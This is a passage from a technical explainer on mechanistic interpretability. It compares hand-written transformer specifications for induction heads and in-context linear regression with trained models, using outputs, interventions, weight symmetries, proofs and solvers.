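So far softmax has picked out one position almost perfectly. How closely it does so depends on the scores and on the number of positions. If the target has a score of s and the other n − 1 positions have a score of 0, the target's share of the attention is

e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With a match score of 10, a layer-1 head attending over five positions puts 0.9998 of its weight (22,026 / 22,030) on the target. With a score of 3, it puts 0.83 (20.1 / 24.1) there.

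Part of the error then passes through the second layer. With scores of 3 throughout, the previous-token specification gives B 0.77 of the attention in layer 2, and the pointer specification gives it 0.74. The answer is still B in both cases. The previous-token version does slightly better because it makes its important copy at position 3, where the head can attend to only three positions, while the pointer version has to find the earlier A from position 5.

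In longer inputs, the many small weights on wrong positions add up:

| Positions | One head, score 3 | One head, score 10 | Pointer specification after both layers, score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.00006 |

The last column falls so steeply because layer 2 multiplies its scores by the values in the buffer. At 10,000 positions, layer 1 writes the right pointer with a strength of 0.69, so the right position in layer 2 scores 6.9 instead of 10, and softmax turns that modest drop in score into a large drop in attention. The previous-token specification loses as much if the earlier A is near the end of the input. If it is near the beginning, the buffer beside it is almost perfect, and B still gets 0.69.

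Weights written by hand can be larger. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, a blog post about a one-layer model that continues the pattern a, a, b, uses weights of 1,024, so the wrong positions get almost no attention. Trained models have much smaller scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, ran a file of about 4,000 tokens through Google's language model Gemma 2B and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each attention head. The gap averaged 5.7. At the end of such a file, a head with that gap can put at most 7 per cent of its attention on any one token. The largest gap was 14.8, which would let a head put more than 99 per cent on one token.

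Veličković and colleagues also prove that a standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary can't avoid the problem indefinitely. Its attention scores stay within fixed limits, so every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows. Their proof assumes that positions don't supply an unlimited number of new input vectors.

However, the score the target needs rises slowly as the input grows. The target needs a lead of about ln n over the other positions to get half of the attention, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. To get 99 per cent, it needs a lead of 11.5 at 1,000 positions and 18.4 at a million. One remedy is to multiply all the scores by ln n. If a match then scores 2 ln n and the other positions score 0, the match's share is n² / (n² + n − 1), which approaches 1 as the input grows. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022)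 tried this scaling in machine translation. The scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied the layer-1 head of the previous-token specification on its own. They trained a single head to copy the token one place before the last, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With rotary codes, its accuracy fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48, although its highest attention weight stayed on the right position. They derive the same formula for the loss of attention, and the constants they fitted for copying distances of one to three places correspond to a lead of roughly 4 to 5 points.

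With a separate learned vector for each position, accuracy dropped to about 0.07 on sequences longer than those in training, compared with 0.05 for guessing. This is because training never adjusts the vectors for the later positions. The one-hot specifications have the same weakness.

### Two earlier occurrences of A

The sequence start, A, B, A, C, A needs a sixth position, so every block that holds a position gains one coordinate. B follows the first A and C follows the second. The definition by Sanford and colleagues uses the rightmost earlier A, so the right answer is C.

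In the previous-token specification, positions 3 and 5 both have A in their buffers. Both score 10, so each gets half of the attention, and the output is half B and half C. Raising the scores doesn't break the tie, because softmax divides attention evenly between equal scores.

In the pointer specification, the last A matches positions 2 and 4, so the positional buffer holds half of each code. Layer 2 shifts these to positions 3 and 5, which score 5 each instead of 10. The output is 0.493 B and 0.493 C, with the remainder spread over the other positions. It would be hard to tell the two specifications apart by their outputs alone.

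The two specifications behave differently when A has appeared several times. If A has appeared five times before in an input of 100 positions, the previous-token specification puts 0.999 of its attention on the tokens that followed. In the pointer specification, each of the five positions makes up only a fifth of the pointer, so each scores about 2 and together they get 0.28 of the attention.

The pointer specification also depends on the position code. With the single sine and cosine pair, the average of the codes for positions 3 and 5 points to position 4, which holds A. The specification then gives A about 0.80 of the attention, although A has never followed A. Adding the second, faster pair from the previous section restores the tie between B and C. The previous-token specification never averages positions this way, because it uses them only to look one place back.

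Later positions need a small bonus for either specification to select C. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* uses a layer-2 head that selects the last match. If each position's bonus equals its number, position 5 scores two points more than position 3 in the previous-token specification, and C gets 0.88 of the attention. In the pointer specification, the bonus belongs in layer 1. The pointer then has 0.88 of its weight on position 4, and layer 2 sharpens this further, so C gets 0.999 of the attention. Even with its bonus, a late position that doesn't match must score below a real match, so the match score has to rise with the length of the input.

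A tie is sometimes correct. If the next token is random and depends only on the current token, A, the best prediction uses how often each token has followed A so far. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a trained transformer that does this with a "statistical induction head". The previous-token specification already collects the right fractions. If B has followed A twice and C once, its output block holds two thirds B and one third C. But the unembedding multiplies these by 10 before the final softmax, which gives B a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.67. A specification for this task needs another step that takes the logarithms of the fractions.

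### What each specification predicts about a trained model

Both specifications predict that a layer-2 head attends from the second A to B, that its value-output product copies the token it attends to, and that the model answers B. Finding all three in a trained model would support an induction head without showing which algorithm finds the position. The specifications disagree about the following points, some of which can be checked by reading weights and others by changing the input or the internal states:

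| | Previous-token specification | Pointer specification |
|---|---|---|
| In layer 1, the second A attends to | C, one place back | The earlier A |
| If other tokens fill the same positions, layer-1 attention | Stays the same | Moves to wherever the current token appeared before |
| Layer 1 writes the result that matters | At B | At the second A |
| That result is | The token A | The position 2 |
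| Layer 1's value-output product copies | Tokens | Position codes |
| Layer 2's query-key product compares | The current token with stored tokens | The stored position, plus one, with position codes |
| Without the start token, A, B, C, A gives | A tie between A and B | B |
| With more earlier occurrences, attention on the tokens that followed | Rises | Falls |
| If positions are not in the residual stream | Works | Fails, unless an earlier layer rebuilds them |

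A trained model may match neither column. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), the learned query-key product is a sum of two parts. One compares the current token with stored previous tokens, as layer 2 of the previous-token specification does. The other is a shortcut that links the last position to fixed earlier positions. On the input "start, A, B, C, A", a head that always attended from position 5 to position 3 would also output B, so test inputs must vary the distance between the two A's.

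Composition through the queries doesn't prove that a model uses a pointer either. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Every hidden position starts with the same embedding, so its query has to come from what a first-layer head writes there. The first layer copies a neighbouring token to the hidden position and to the possible sources, and the induction head compares the copies. The first layer supplies the query, as the pointer specification predicts, but the buffer holds a token rather than a pointer.

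## What counts as a match between a specification and a trained model

If a trained transformer predicts B after the sequence start, A, B, C, A, its output agrees with both the previous-token and the pointer specification, although the two specifications find B in different ways. Whether the model matches either one depends on what we compare. The six levels of match below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

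| What agrees | What this rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on test data | Algorithms that give other answers on those inputs | Almost everything inside |
| Outputs outside the training range, including errors | Algorithms that agree only on familiar inputs | Algorithms that fail in the same way |
| Information decodable inside | Algorithms that never compute that information | Whether the model uses it |
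| Response to interventions | Models that hold the information but ignore it | Other algorithms with the same causal effects |
| Weights, up to symmetry | A different mechanism in the parts compared | The combined effect of small differences |
| A proof over all inputs | Exceptions anywhere in the stated domain | The mechanism, if the proof is only about outputs |

The order is rough because a proof covers more inputs than any test but usually concerns only outputs. If both specifications use hard attention and pick the latest match, they give the same output on every sequence in which the current token has appeared before. Even a proof that a trained model agrees with them on all of these sequences would not show which one it implements.

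### Outputs and errors

Very different algorithms can score equally well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then made 100 variants of each, and all 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate.

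Shared errors are better evidence of a match than shared successes. Suppose two unrelated models are each right on 90 per cent of inputs, make mistakes independently and, when wrong, choose at random among nine wrong answers. They give the same right answer on 81 per cent of inputs, but the same wrong answer on only about 0.1 per cent. In practice, some inputs are hard for both models, so giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence than failing on the same input.

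The two specifications can give different answers when the start token is missing, as they did for the sequence A, B, C, A. A model trained only on sequences with a start token could be tested on sequences without one, but it might fail for a reason unrelated to either algorithm, such as position vectors that training never adjusted. That kind of failure wouldn't favour either specification.

### What the model holds and what it uses

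A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal vectors. A probe trained on what layer 1 writes should find "A" at position 3 if the previous-token specification is right, and "position 2" at position 5 if the pointer specification is right.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on the internal vectors of a language model with random weights could classify film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. Random layers still preserve some information about the input words, and the probe can learn the rest of the task itself.

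Interventions test use directly. If we remove what layer 1 writes at one position and run the rest of the model as usual, the specifications predict these answers:

| Layer 1's write removed at | Previous-token specification | Pointer specification |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3, after the earlier A | A | B |
| Position 5, the second A | B | A |

In the previous-token specification, removing the write at position 3 empties the buffer that the second A should match. Every score in layer 2 is then 0, so the head attends evenly to all five positions. A is in two of them, so it becomes the top answer. The pointer specification doesn't use that buffer to answer at position 5, so it still gives B. Removing the write at position 5 instead deletes the pointer but leaves the stored token at position 3 intact, so only the pointer specification's answer changes.

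A removal can also break a model through general damage. An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction, because it replaces an internal state with the one from another input. Suppose we run the model on start, B, A, C, A and copy what layer 1 wrote at position 5 into the original run. The copied pointer is 3, so the pointer specification now reads position 4 and outputs C, while the previous-token specification still outputs B. If we instead copy what layer 1 wrote at positions 3 and 4, the previous-token specification outputs C and the pointer specification outputs B.

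These tests replace the head's entire output at a position. To replace only one variable in a shared vector, a researcher needs an alignment map, a function that translates between the model's vector and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights that couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

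Researchers therefore have to restrict the alignment map before the test, for example to linear functions. A full specification helps because it also fixes the layers and positions in advance. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity is also worth reporting.

Even with restrictions, more than one algorithm can match the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every subset of neurons. Two different algorithms each matched it with perfect interchange accuracy in several places.

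A model may also have a backup mechanism. If it ran the previous-token and pointer algorithms side by side and added their outputs, it would still answer B after either removal in the table. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, found such redundancy in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Somani had selected two of the model's 144 attention heads as part of a circuit, a subset of the model's components, for choosing the right closing quotation mark. With both heads switched off, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. A model that still answers correctly after a removal may therefore normally use the removed mechanism, so the test has to disable the backup too.

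### Weights that differ without changing the model

Comparing weights avoids some of these problems, but the raw numbers are misleading, because many pairs of W_Q and W_K have the same query-key product. For any invertible matrix M, we can make the replacements

W_Q → M W_Q and W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K

and the product stays the same because M cancels. Here is an example with two dimensions, with semicolons between the rows:

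| | W_Q | W_K | W_QᵀW_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | [1 0; 0 1] | [10 0; 0 10] | [10 0; 0 10] |
| After, with M = [1 1; 0 1] | [1 1; 0 1] | [10 0; −10 10] | [10 0; 0 10] |

The head behaves identically, though even the pattern of zeros has changed. If M multiplies by −1, every entry of W_Q and W_K changes sign, and comparing the two versions of W_Q entry by entry would give a correlation of −1 for heads that do the same thing. Likewise, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹, for any invertible matrix N, leaves the head's behavior unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the query-key and value-output products as the standard description of a head, since together they determine what it does.

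Measures of importance can depend on these arbitrary choices too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying W_Q by a constant and dividing W_K by it leaves the attention scores unchanged but scales the two matrices' gradients in opposite directions. This rescaling can therefore change a ranking of heads by gradient size without changing what the model computes.

Rotary position codes leave less freedom in choosing M, because they rotate the queries and keys between the two matrices, and M must commute with these rotations. In a head with 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 free entries without rotary codes. With them, it has only 64 free numbers, one rotation and one scaling in each of 32 planes, according to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026). The query-key product also depends on the distance between the two positions.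 Two rotary heads can agree at distance zero and differ at other distances, so a fair comparison has to cover every distance that matters to the task.

The order of the heads in a layer is also arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs. Theus and colleagues note that a head can be split. If two heads have the original's query-key product, and one has 30 per cent of its value-output product and the other 70 per cent, their outputs add up to the original head's output. A specification with one previous-token head could therefore match a trained model with two. Neurons in a feed-forward layer can also change places, as long as each neuron's input and output weights move together.

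The remaining freedom is in the residual stream. A model with RMSNorm behaves the same if we rotate or reflect the stream and adjust the matrices to fit. But this changes the query-key product from A to R A Rᵀ, where R is the rotation or reflection, so we can't compare even the products directly until we align the two streams.

Multiplying the products by the embeddings removes this last ambiguity. The result is a table in which each row and column stands for a token instead of a direction in the stream. Elhage and colleagues use tables like this, and we can test the two specifications the same way. In this test, O₁ is layer 1's value-output product, A₂ is layer 2's query-key product, W_E is the token embeddings and W_P is the position codes.

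| Table | Previous-token specification | Pointer specification |
|---|---|---|
| W_Eᵀ A₂ O₁ W_E (tokens by tokens) | 10 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0 everywhere |
| W_Pᵀ O₁ᵀ A₂ W_P (positions by positions) | 0 everywhere | 10 just above the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |

The upper table gives the score between a query for one token and a buffer that holds another. The lower table gives the score between a pointer and a position code. Both tables stay the same if the basis inside a head changes or the residual stream is rotated. In a model with several heads, a researcher would compute both tables for each pair of heads in successive layers. The lower table can't be computed for rotary models, because they don't have position codes in the stream.

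To compare two whole models, Theus and colleagues find the rotation that best aligns the models' residual streams, then pair up heads whose products are most alike and neurons with similar weights. They also refine the alignment by training it on the task. After alignment, they could move in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained GPT-2 models with little or no rise in loss. Reordering alone often left a region of higher loss between them. Two models whose raw weights look unrelated can therefore be close once we account for the symmetries.

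Products can be highly correlated even when the trained head behaves very differently from the specified one. If a trained head has exactly the specified pattern but with scores of 3 instead of 10, the correlation is 1, but in a long input the head puts far less of its attention on the target than the specified head would. A match therefore requires the weights to agree in size as well as pattern.

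### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof has to account for every remaining difference between the explanation and the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layer. In the algorithm they read from a trained model, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. Even if the other three numbers are each only 1 below the largest, the largest gets 53 per cent of the attention.

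The simplest proof of accuracy runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent, but it requires no understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues looked for much shorter proofs that use the explanation to skip most of the inputs and still guarantee a minimum accuracy.

One of their proofs relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences that contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other. This check takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

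Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with the simple pattern in the explanation and assume that the remainder does as much harm as possible. One such proof takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent. For proofs of a given length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the model's query-key products were closer to the simple pattern. A more faithful explanation therefore gives a better guarantee for the same amount of computation, so these proofs can be used to measure how well an explanation matches the model.

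The worst-case assumption is also the main weakness of these proofs. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was far larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. In a model with many layers, this could make it impossible to prove anything useful from a nearly correct explanation.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five items. For each explanation, a program built an idealised network and computed the margin by which the right answer's output exceeded all the others. It then calculated the most that the trained network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. The trained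 network was proved correct on an input if the margin was larger than this difference.

An earlier explanation, in which neurons respond to groups of related permutations called cosets, gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network. A new explanation gave nearly 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for most of the rest. Computing its guarantee took a third of the time needed to check every input. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did deviate from the new explanation.

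They also repeated interventions that another team had used to test the coset explanation, this time on a network where it could not hold. The results again favoured the explanation, so passing an intervention test was weak support for it. A high guarantee from a proof is strong support, but a guarantee of 0 per cent may only mean that the proof made overly pessimistic assumptions. The coset explanation described a real property of the neurons but left too much unexplained to support a proof.

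### Solvers that return a counterexample

A solver can either find an input on which a model and a program disagree or prove that none exists in a stated domain. Somani used this approach to test programs meant to explain two circuits, one for quotation marks and one for brackets. The circuits were hard to encode for the solver, so Somani checked the programs against small networks fitted to imitate the circuits.

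Both programs matched their circuits on every example in the dataset. For the bracket program, the solver proved that the match held over the whole domain. For the quotation program, it found a counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. On that input, the circuit output a single closing quotation mark and the program output a double one.

Somani also verified a quotation circuit in a GPT-2-sized model over 1,280 listed prompts. The solver-based checks took 67 seconds and established that the circuit agreed with the reference program on every prompt, that each of its three connections was necessary for some prompts, and that small changes to the final internal vector did not alter the answer. Running all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the answers but couldn't have covered every possible small change to the vector.

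Somani made this possible by removing the model's normalisation layers and replacing attention heads with short programs. The proof is therefore about a mechanism that a person installed. It doesn't show that training produced the same mechanism, and Somani doesn't claim that it does. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead extracts circuits from vision models and proves that they agree with the original models across continuous regions of inputs, but the circuits still need to be explained.

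A specification can closely match a trained model's numerical outputs without explaining how the model works. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces replacement layers for language models, along with certificates that record how closely they reproduce the originals on a set of prompts. In the experiments, the replacements used copies of the original weights, so the near-perfect match didn't simplify or explain anything. The certificates also apply only to the tested prompts, as Andric notes.

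Solvers can compare two specifications without a trained model if both are written as programs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, do this for C-RASP, a small language based on counting earlier positions that satisfy a condition. A C-RASP program can check brackets by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets so far. Their tool can prove that two programs accept the same strings at every length. No method can settle this for all C-RASP programs, but the tool took at most 300 seconds on each of their benchmarks. Two programs that accept the same strings may still compute their answers in different ways.

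### Comparing models without writing down the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an explanation even if nobody knows what it is. They first make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, so each variant should still work the same way as the original. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's internal vectors into another's.

If the two models work differently, each should be closer to its own variants than to the other model. If they work in the same way, its own variants should be closer only about half of the time. The score, called congruity, is

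1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s counts how often a model was closer to its own variant, with one comparison for each model per round. Two models that are always closer to their own variants have s = 2n and a score of 0. If this happens half of the time, s = n and the score is 1.

Among the hand-coded models that check lists of numbers, models with the same algorithm scored high. The score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore detected differences that accuracy had missed, and some similarity between related algorithms.

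Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

The method still requires someone to identify which parts of a model matter, so that the variants change only the other parts. It also assumes that linear maps capture the relevant similarities. But it could help test a specification if one of the two models were the hand-written transformer. The previous-token and pointer specifications should score low when compared with each other, because no linear map can turn a stored token into the position of an earlier match.

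### Controls for a fair test

A test on one trained model can be misleading about what training usually produces, because models trained from different random starting values, or seeds, may learn different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, so they could report how often their explanation held. If they had trained only one, they would have been about equally likely to conclude that the explanation worked or that it failed.

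Trying a rival specification shows whether the test can tell algorithms apart. In the XOR experiment by Méloux and colleagues, a researcher who tried only one of the algorithms would have seen a perfect score and might have stopped there. The rival should get the same freedom as the favoured specification, including the same kind of alignment map and search over layers and heads. The most useful inputs and interventions are those where the two specifications' predictions differ.

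The test also needs a baseline, such as the same model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. A search through a transformer also makes many comparisons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Some pair may resemble a two-layer specification by chance, so the researcher should run the same search on the model with random weights and compare the best match from each.

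Besides random weights, the paper suggests using as a baseline a model with a single randomised block, which can show where the match comes from, or a partly trained model, which can show when it appeared. The agreement between two fully trained models from different seeds indicates roughly how high a good specification should score.

The threshold for success should be fixed before anyone sees the results, because the choice can change which circuits pass. In Somani's search for natural circuits, a bracket circuit that was perfect on the prompts used to select it got 247 of 256 new prompts right. A new search with more data produced a circuit that got 255 of 256. Both would pass a threshold of 95 per cent, only the second would pass at 99 per cent, and neither would pass if exact agreement were required. Somani required exact agreement and tested each selected circuit once on new prompts,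 then added those prompts to the data for the next search. The bracket circuit that finally passed, with 512 out of 512, had kept all 144 attention heads.

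## Comparing weights in models that learn regression from the prompt

Researchers have found some of the closest matches between hand-written and trained weights in transformers that do linear regression. The prompt holds N pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N). Each x is a list of numbers, and each y is a weighted sum of those numbers, y = Wx. The weights W stay the same within a prompt but differ between prompts. The prompt ends with a new x, and the model has to predict its y.

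Learning regression from the prompt is a simple case of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Anything the model computes about the regression coefficients W has to be in the residual stream. The best W can be found directly or approached in steps by gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) wrote down weights that make one attention layer carry out one of these steps, then looked for the same weights in trained models.

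### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The error to reduce is the average squared error on the examples in the prompt:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

From an initial guess W₀, one step with learning rate η changes the guess by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

so the prediction for a new input x changes by

ΔW x = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Each example contributes its error multiplied by the inner product of its input and the new input. An attention head also adds up contributions from other positions, and its scores are inner products too. A softmax would change those scores, so the construction leaves it out and uses the raw scores, which makes it linear attention.

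Each pair occupies a single token, with x in one block and y in another. The matrices are as follows, with semicolons between the rows and I for the identity matrix:

| Matrix | Entries | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Query, W_Q | [I 0; 0 0] | Reads the new x |
| Key, W_K | [I 0; 0 0] | Reads each example's x |
| Value, W_V | [0 0; W₀ −I] | Computes each example's error, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ |
| Projection, P | (η/N) I | Multiplies by the learning rate and divides by the number of examples |

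P does the job of W_O, so PW_V is the value-output product. Only the examples supply keys and values. The score for example i is xᵢ · x, and the head therefore writes

(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x) = −ΔW x

into the label block of the new token. If that block starts at −W₀x, it ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x. A final matrix multiplies this by −1, which gives exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

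Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, W₀ is 0 and η is 0.2. Gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and predicts 3. In the attention layer, the scores are 3 and 6 and the values are −2 and −4, so the weighted sum is −30. P scales this to −3, and the final change of sign gives 3. The true answer is 6, so both the single gradient step and the layer fall short.

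The head also updates the examples by subtracting the predictions of W = 1 from their labels, which reduces the labels from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights fits these remainders and raises the prediction to 4.5, as a second step of gradient descent would.

### The constructed layer and the trained one

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts that each contained ten examples, with ten numbers in each x and one in each y. They drew a new W for every prompt. The constructed layer started from W₀ = 0, so they only had to choose its learning rate. They picked the rate with the lowest error on 10,000 prompts rather than fitting it to the trained layer.

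Ten examples without noise are enough to determine all ten weights, but a single gradient step still leaves a large error. For inputs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, a step at the best learning rate has about half the squared error of a model that always guesses zero. The trained layer reached the same loss as the constructed one.

On 10,000 new prompts, they compared the two layers' predictions and their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each number in the new x. Both layers' predictions are linear in x, so each layer's sensitivities are the W it has in effect learned from the prompt. The two layers' sensitivities pointed in almost the same direction and differed little in size.

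Each token has 11 coordinates, so the query-key and value-output products have 121 entries each. The construction needs ten equal nonzero entries on the diagonal of the query-key product and one nonzero entry in the value-output product. Without softmax, multiplying one product by any factor and dividing the other by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the researchers divided the trained query-key product by the average of its diagonal and multiplied the value-output product by the same number. The rescaled products looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of products gave a layer with the same loss as either.

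The match also held on data unlike the training data. The researchers stretched the inputs, stretched the true weights, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. Stretched inputs are especially informative because they make gradient descent fail in a recognisable way. If the inputs are twice as large as in training, the learning rate is far too high, and the constructed layer's squared error is about five times that of guessing zero. A model that solved for W directly would not have this problem, but the trained layer's loss rose with the constructed layer's.

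They also applied each layer repeatedly, although they had tuned both for a single use. Both soon diverged, but with every update multiplied by 0.75, both kept reducing the error for 50 repetitions.

The trained and hand-written models match in outputs, errors and weights, but a single layer of linear attention has few other possible solutions. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites later proofs that training leads such a layer to preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales some directions before taking the step. Deeper models and models with softmax have more possible solutions.

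### Where deeper models and softmax depart from it

Trained models with several layers of linear attention did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. A two-layer model that used the same weights twice resembled plain gradient descent early in training. By the end, it matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, in which each step also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

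Here X holds the example inputs as columns and γ is a small number. The same head can do this if its value-output product also has −γ along the diagonal of the x block. Trained models that reused one layer had these extra entries.

GD++ helps because gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. A learning rate small enough to be stable in the steep directions barely changes W in the flat ones. GD++ turns a curvature of λ into λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks the largest curvatures most. With 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80. The trained weights had a γ of 0.099, which reduces the ratio to about 16.

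A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer also behaved almost exactly like GD++, once the researchers had tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer. For most random seeds, however, averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss. A larger scale in one layer can be offset by a smaller scale in another, and the researchers had no correction for this. The five-layer model therefore matches GD++ in outputs and sensitivities, but its weights may or may not match.

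Softmax causes a different problem. When the scores are small, it gives example i a weight of about

(1 + sᵢ − s̄) / N

where sᵢ is the example's score and s̄ is the average score. The 1 adds the average label to every prediction. A second head can remove it if both its scores and its outputs have the opposite sign. The average labels then cancel, while the parts that depend on the scores add up. With labels of 2 and 4 and scores of 0.03 and 0.06, one head returns 3.015. A head with scores of −0.03 and −0.06 returns 2.985, and subtracting leaves 0.03, which comes entirely from the scores.

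Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head couldn't match gradient descent. Two heads came much closer but still didn't match it exactly, and unwanted entries in their query-key products almost cancelled. Layer normalisation also made the match worse.

He and colleagues found the two-head pattern in models trained from random starting weights. In a model given 40 examples with five-dimensional inputs, one head had positive entries on the diagonal of its query-key product, and the other had negative entries of nearly the same size. Both value-output products used only the label, and their contributions added up to about zero. The pattern appeared early in training and stayed. He and colleagues call the algorithm debiased gradient descent. A model with a single head instead learned a weighted average of the labels, with more weight on those of similar inputs, and had higher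 error.

### Building regression from four operations

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a construction for transformers with softmax, feed-forward layers and separate tokens for x and y. It uses four operations. "Mov" copies part of one position's vector to the same or a later position, "mul" multiplies two matrices stored at the same position, "div" divides stored numbers by another stored number, and "aff" applies a fixed linear map and adds a constant. They proved that a single transformer layer can carry out any one of these.

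Nine operations make up a step of gradient descent on one example. Take the example (2, 4), a new input of 3, a starting weight w = 0, a learning rate of 0.05 and no penalty on large weights:

| Operation | Computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mov | Copy of x beside y | 2 |
| aff | wx | 0 |
| aff | wx − y | −4 |
| mul | x(wx − y) | −8 |
| aff | Copy of w | 0 |
| aff | Gradient with the penalty included | −8 |
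| aff | New weight, 0 − 2 × 0.05 × (−8) | 0.8 |
| mov | Copy of the new weight beside the new input | 0.8 |
| mul | Prediction, 0.8 × 3 | 2.4 |

With one operation per layer, this construction needs nine layers to process a single example, so a shallow trained model can't be following it. The linear attention head, by contrast, processes all the examples at once.

Their other construction computes ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights:

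w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

In this formula, X has one example per row. Inverting a matrix from scratch is difficult for a transformer, so the construction updates the inverse one example at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(A + uvᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uvᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + vᵀA⁻¹u)

"Div" handles the denominator. For inputs with d numbers, the width has to grow with d², because the stream stores a d-by-d matrix.

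To find out which method trained models resemble, Akyürek and colleagues compared their predictions with those of textbook estimators. Their main model had 16 layers, four heads per layer and a width of 512, and it trained on prompts with 40 examples. The closest estimator depended on the model's depth and the noise in the labels:

| Trained model | Closest estimator |
|---|---|
| 1 layer, no noise | One step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor |
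| 2 to 4 layers, no noise | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more layers, no noise | Ordinary least squares |
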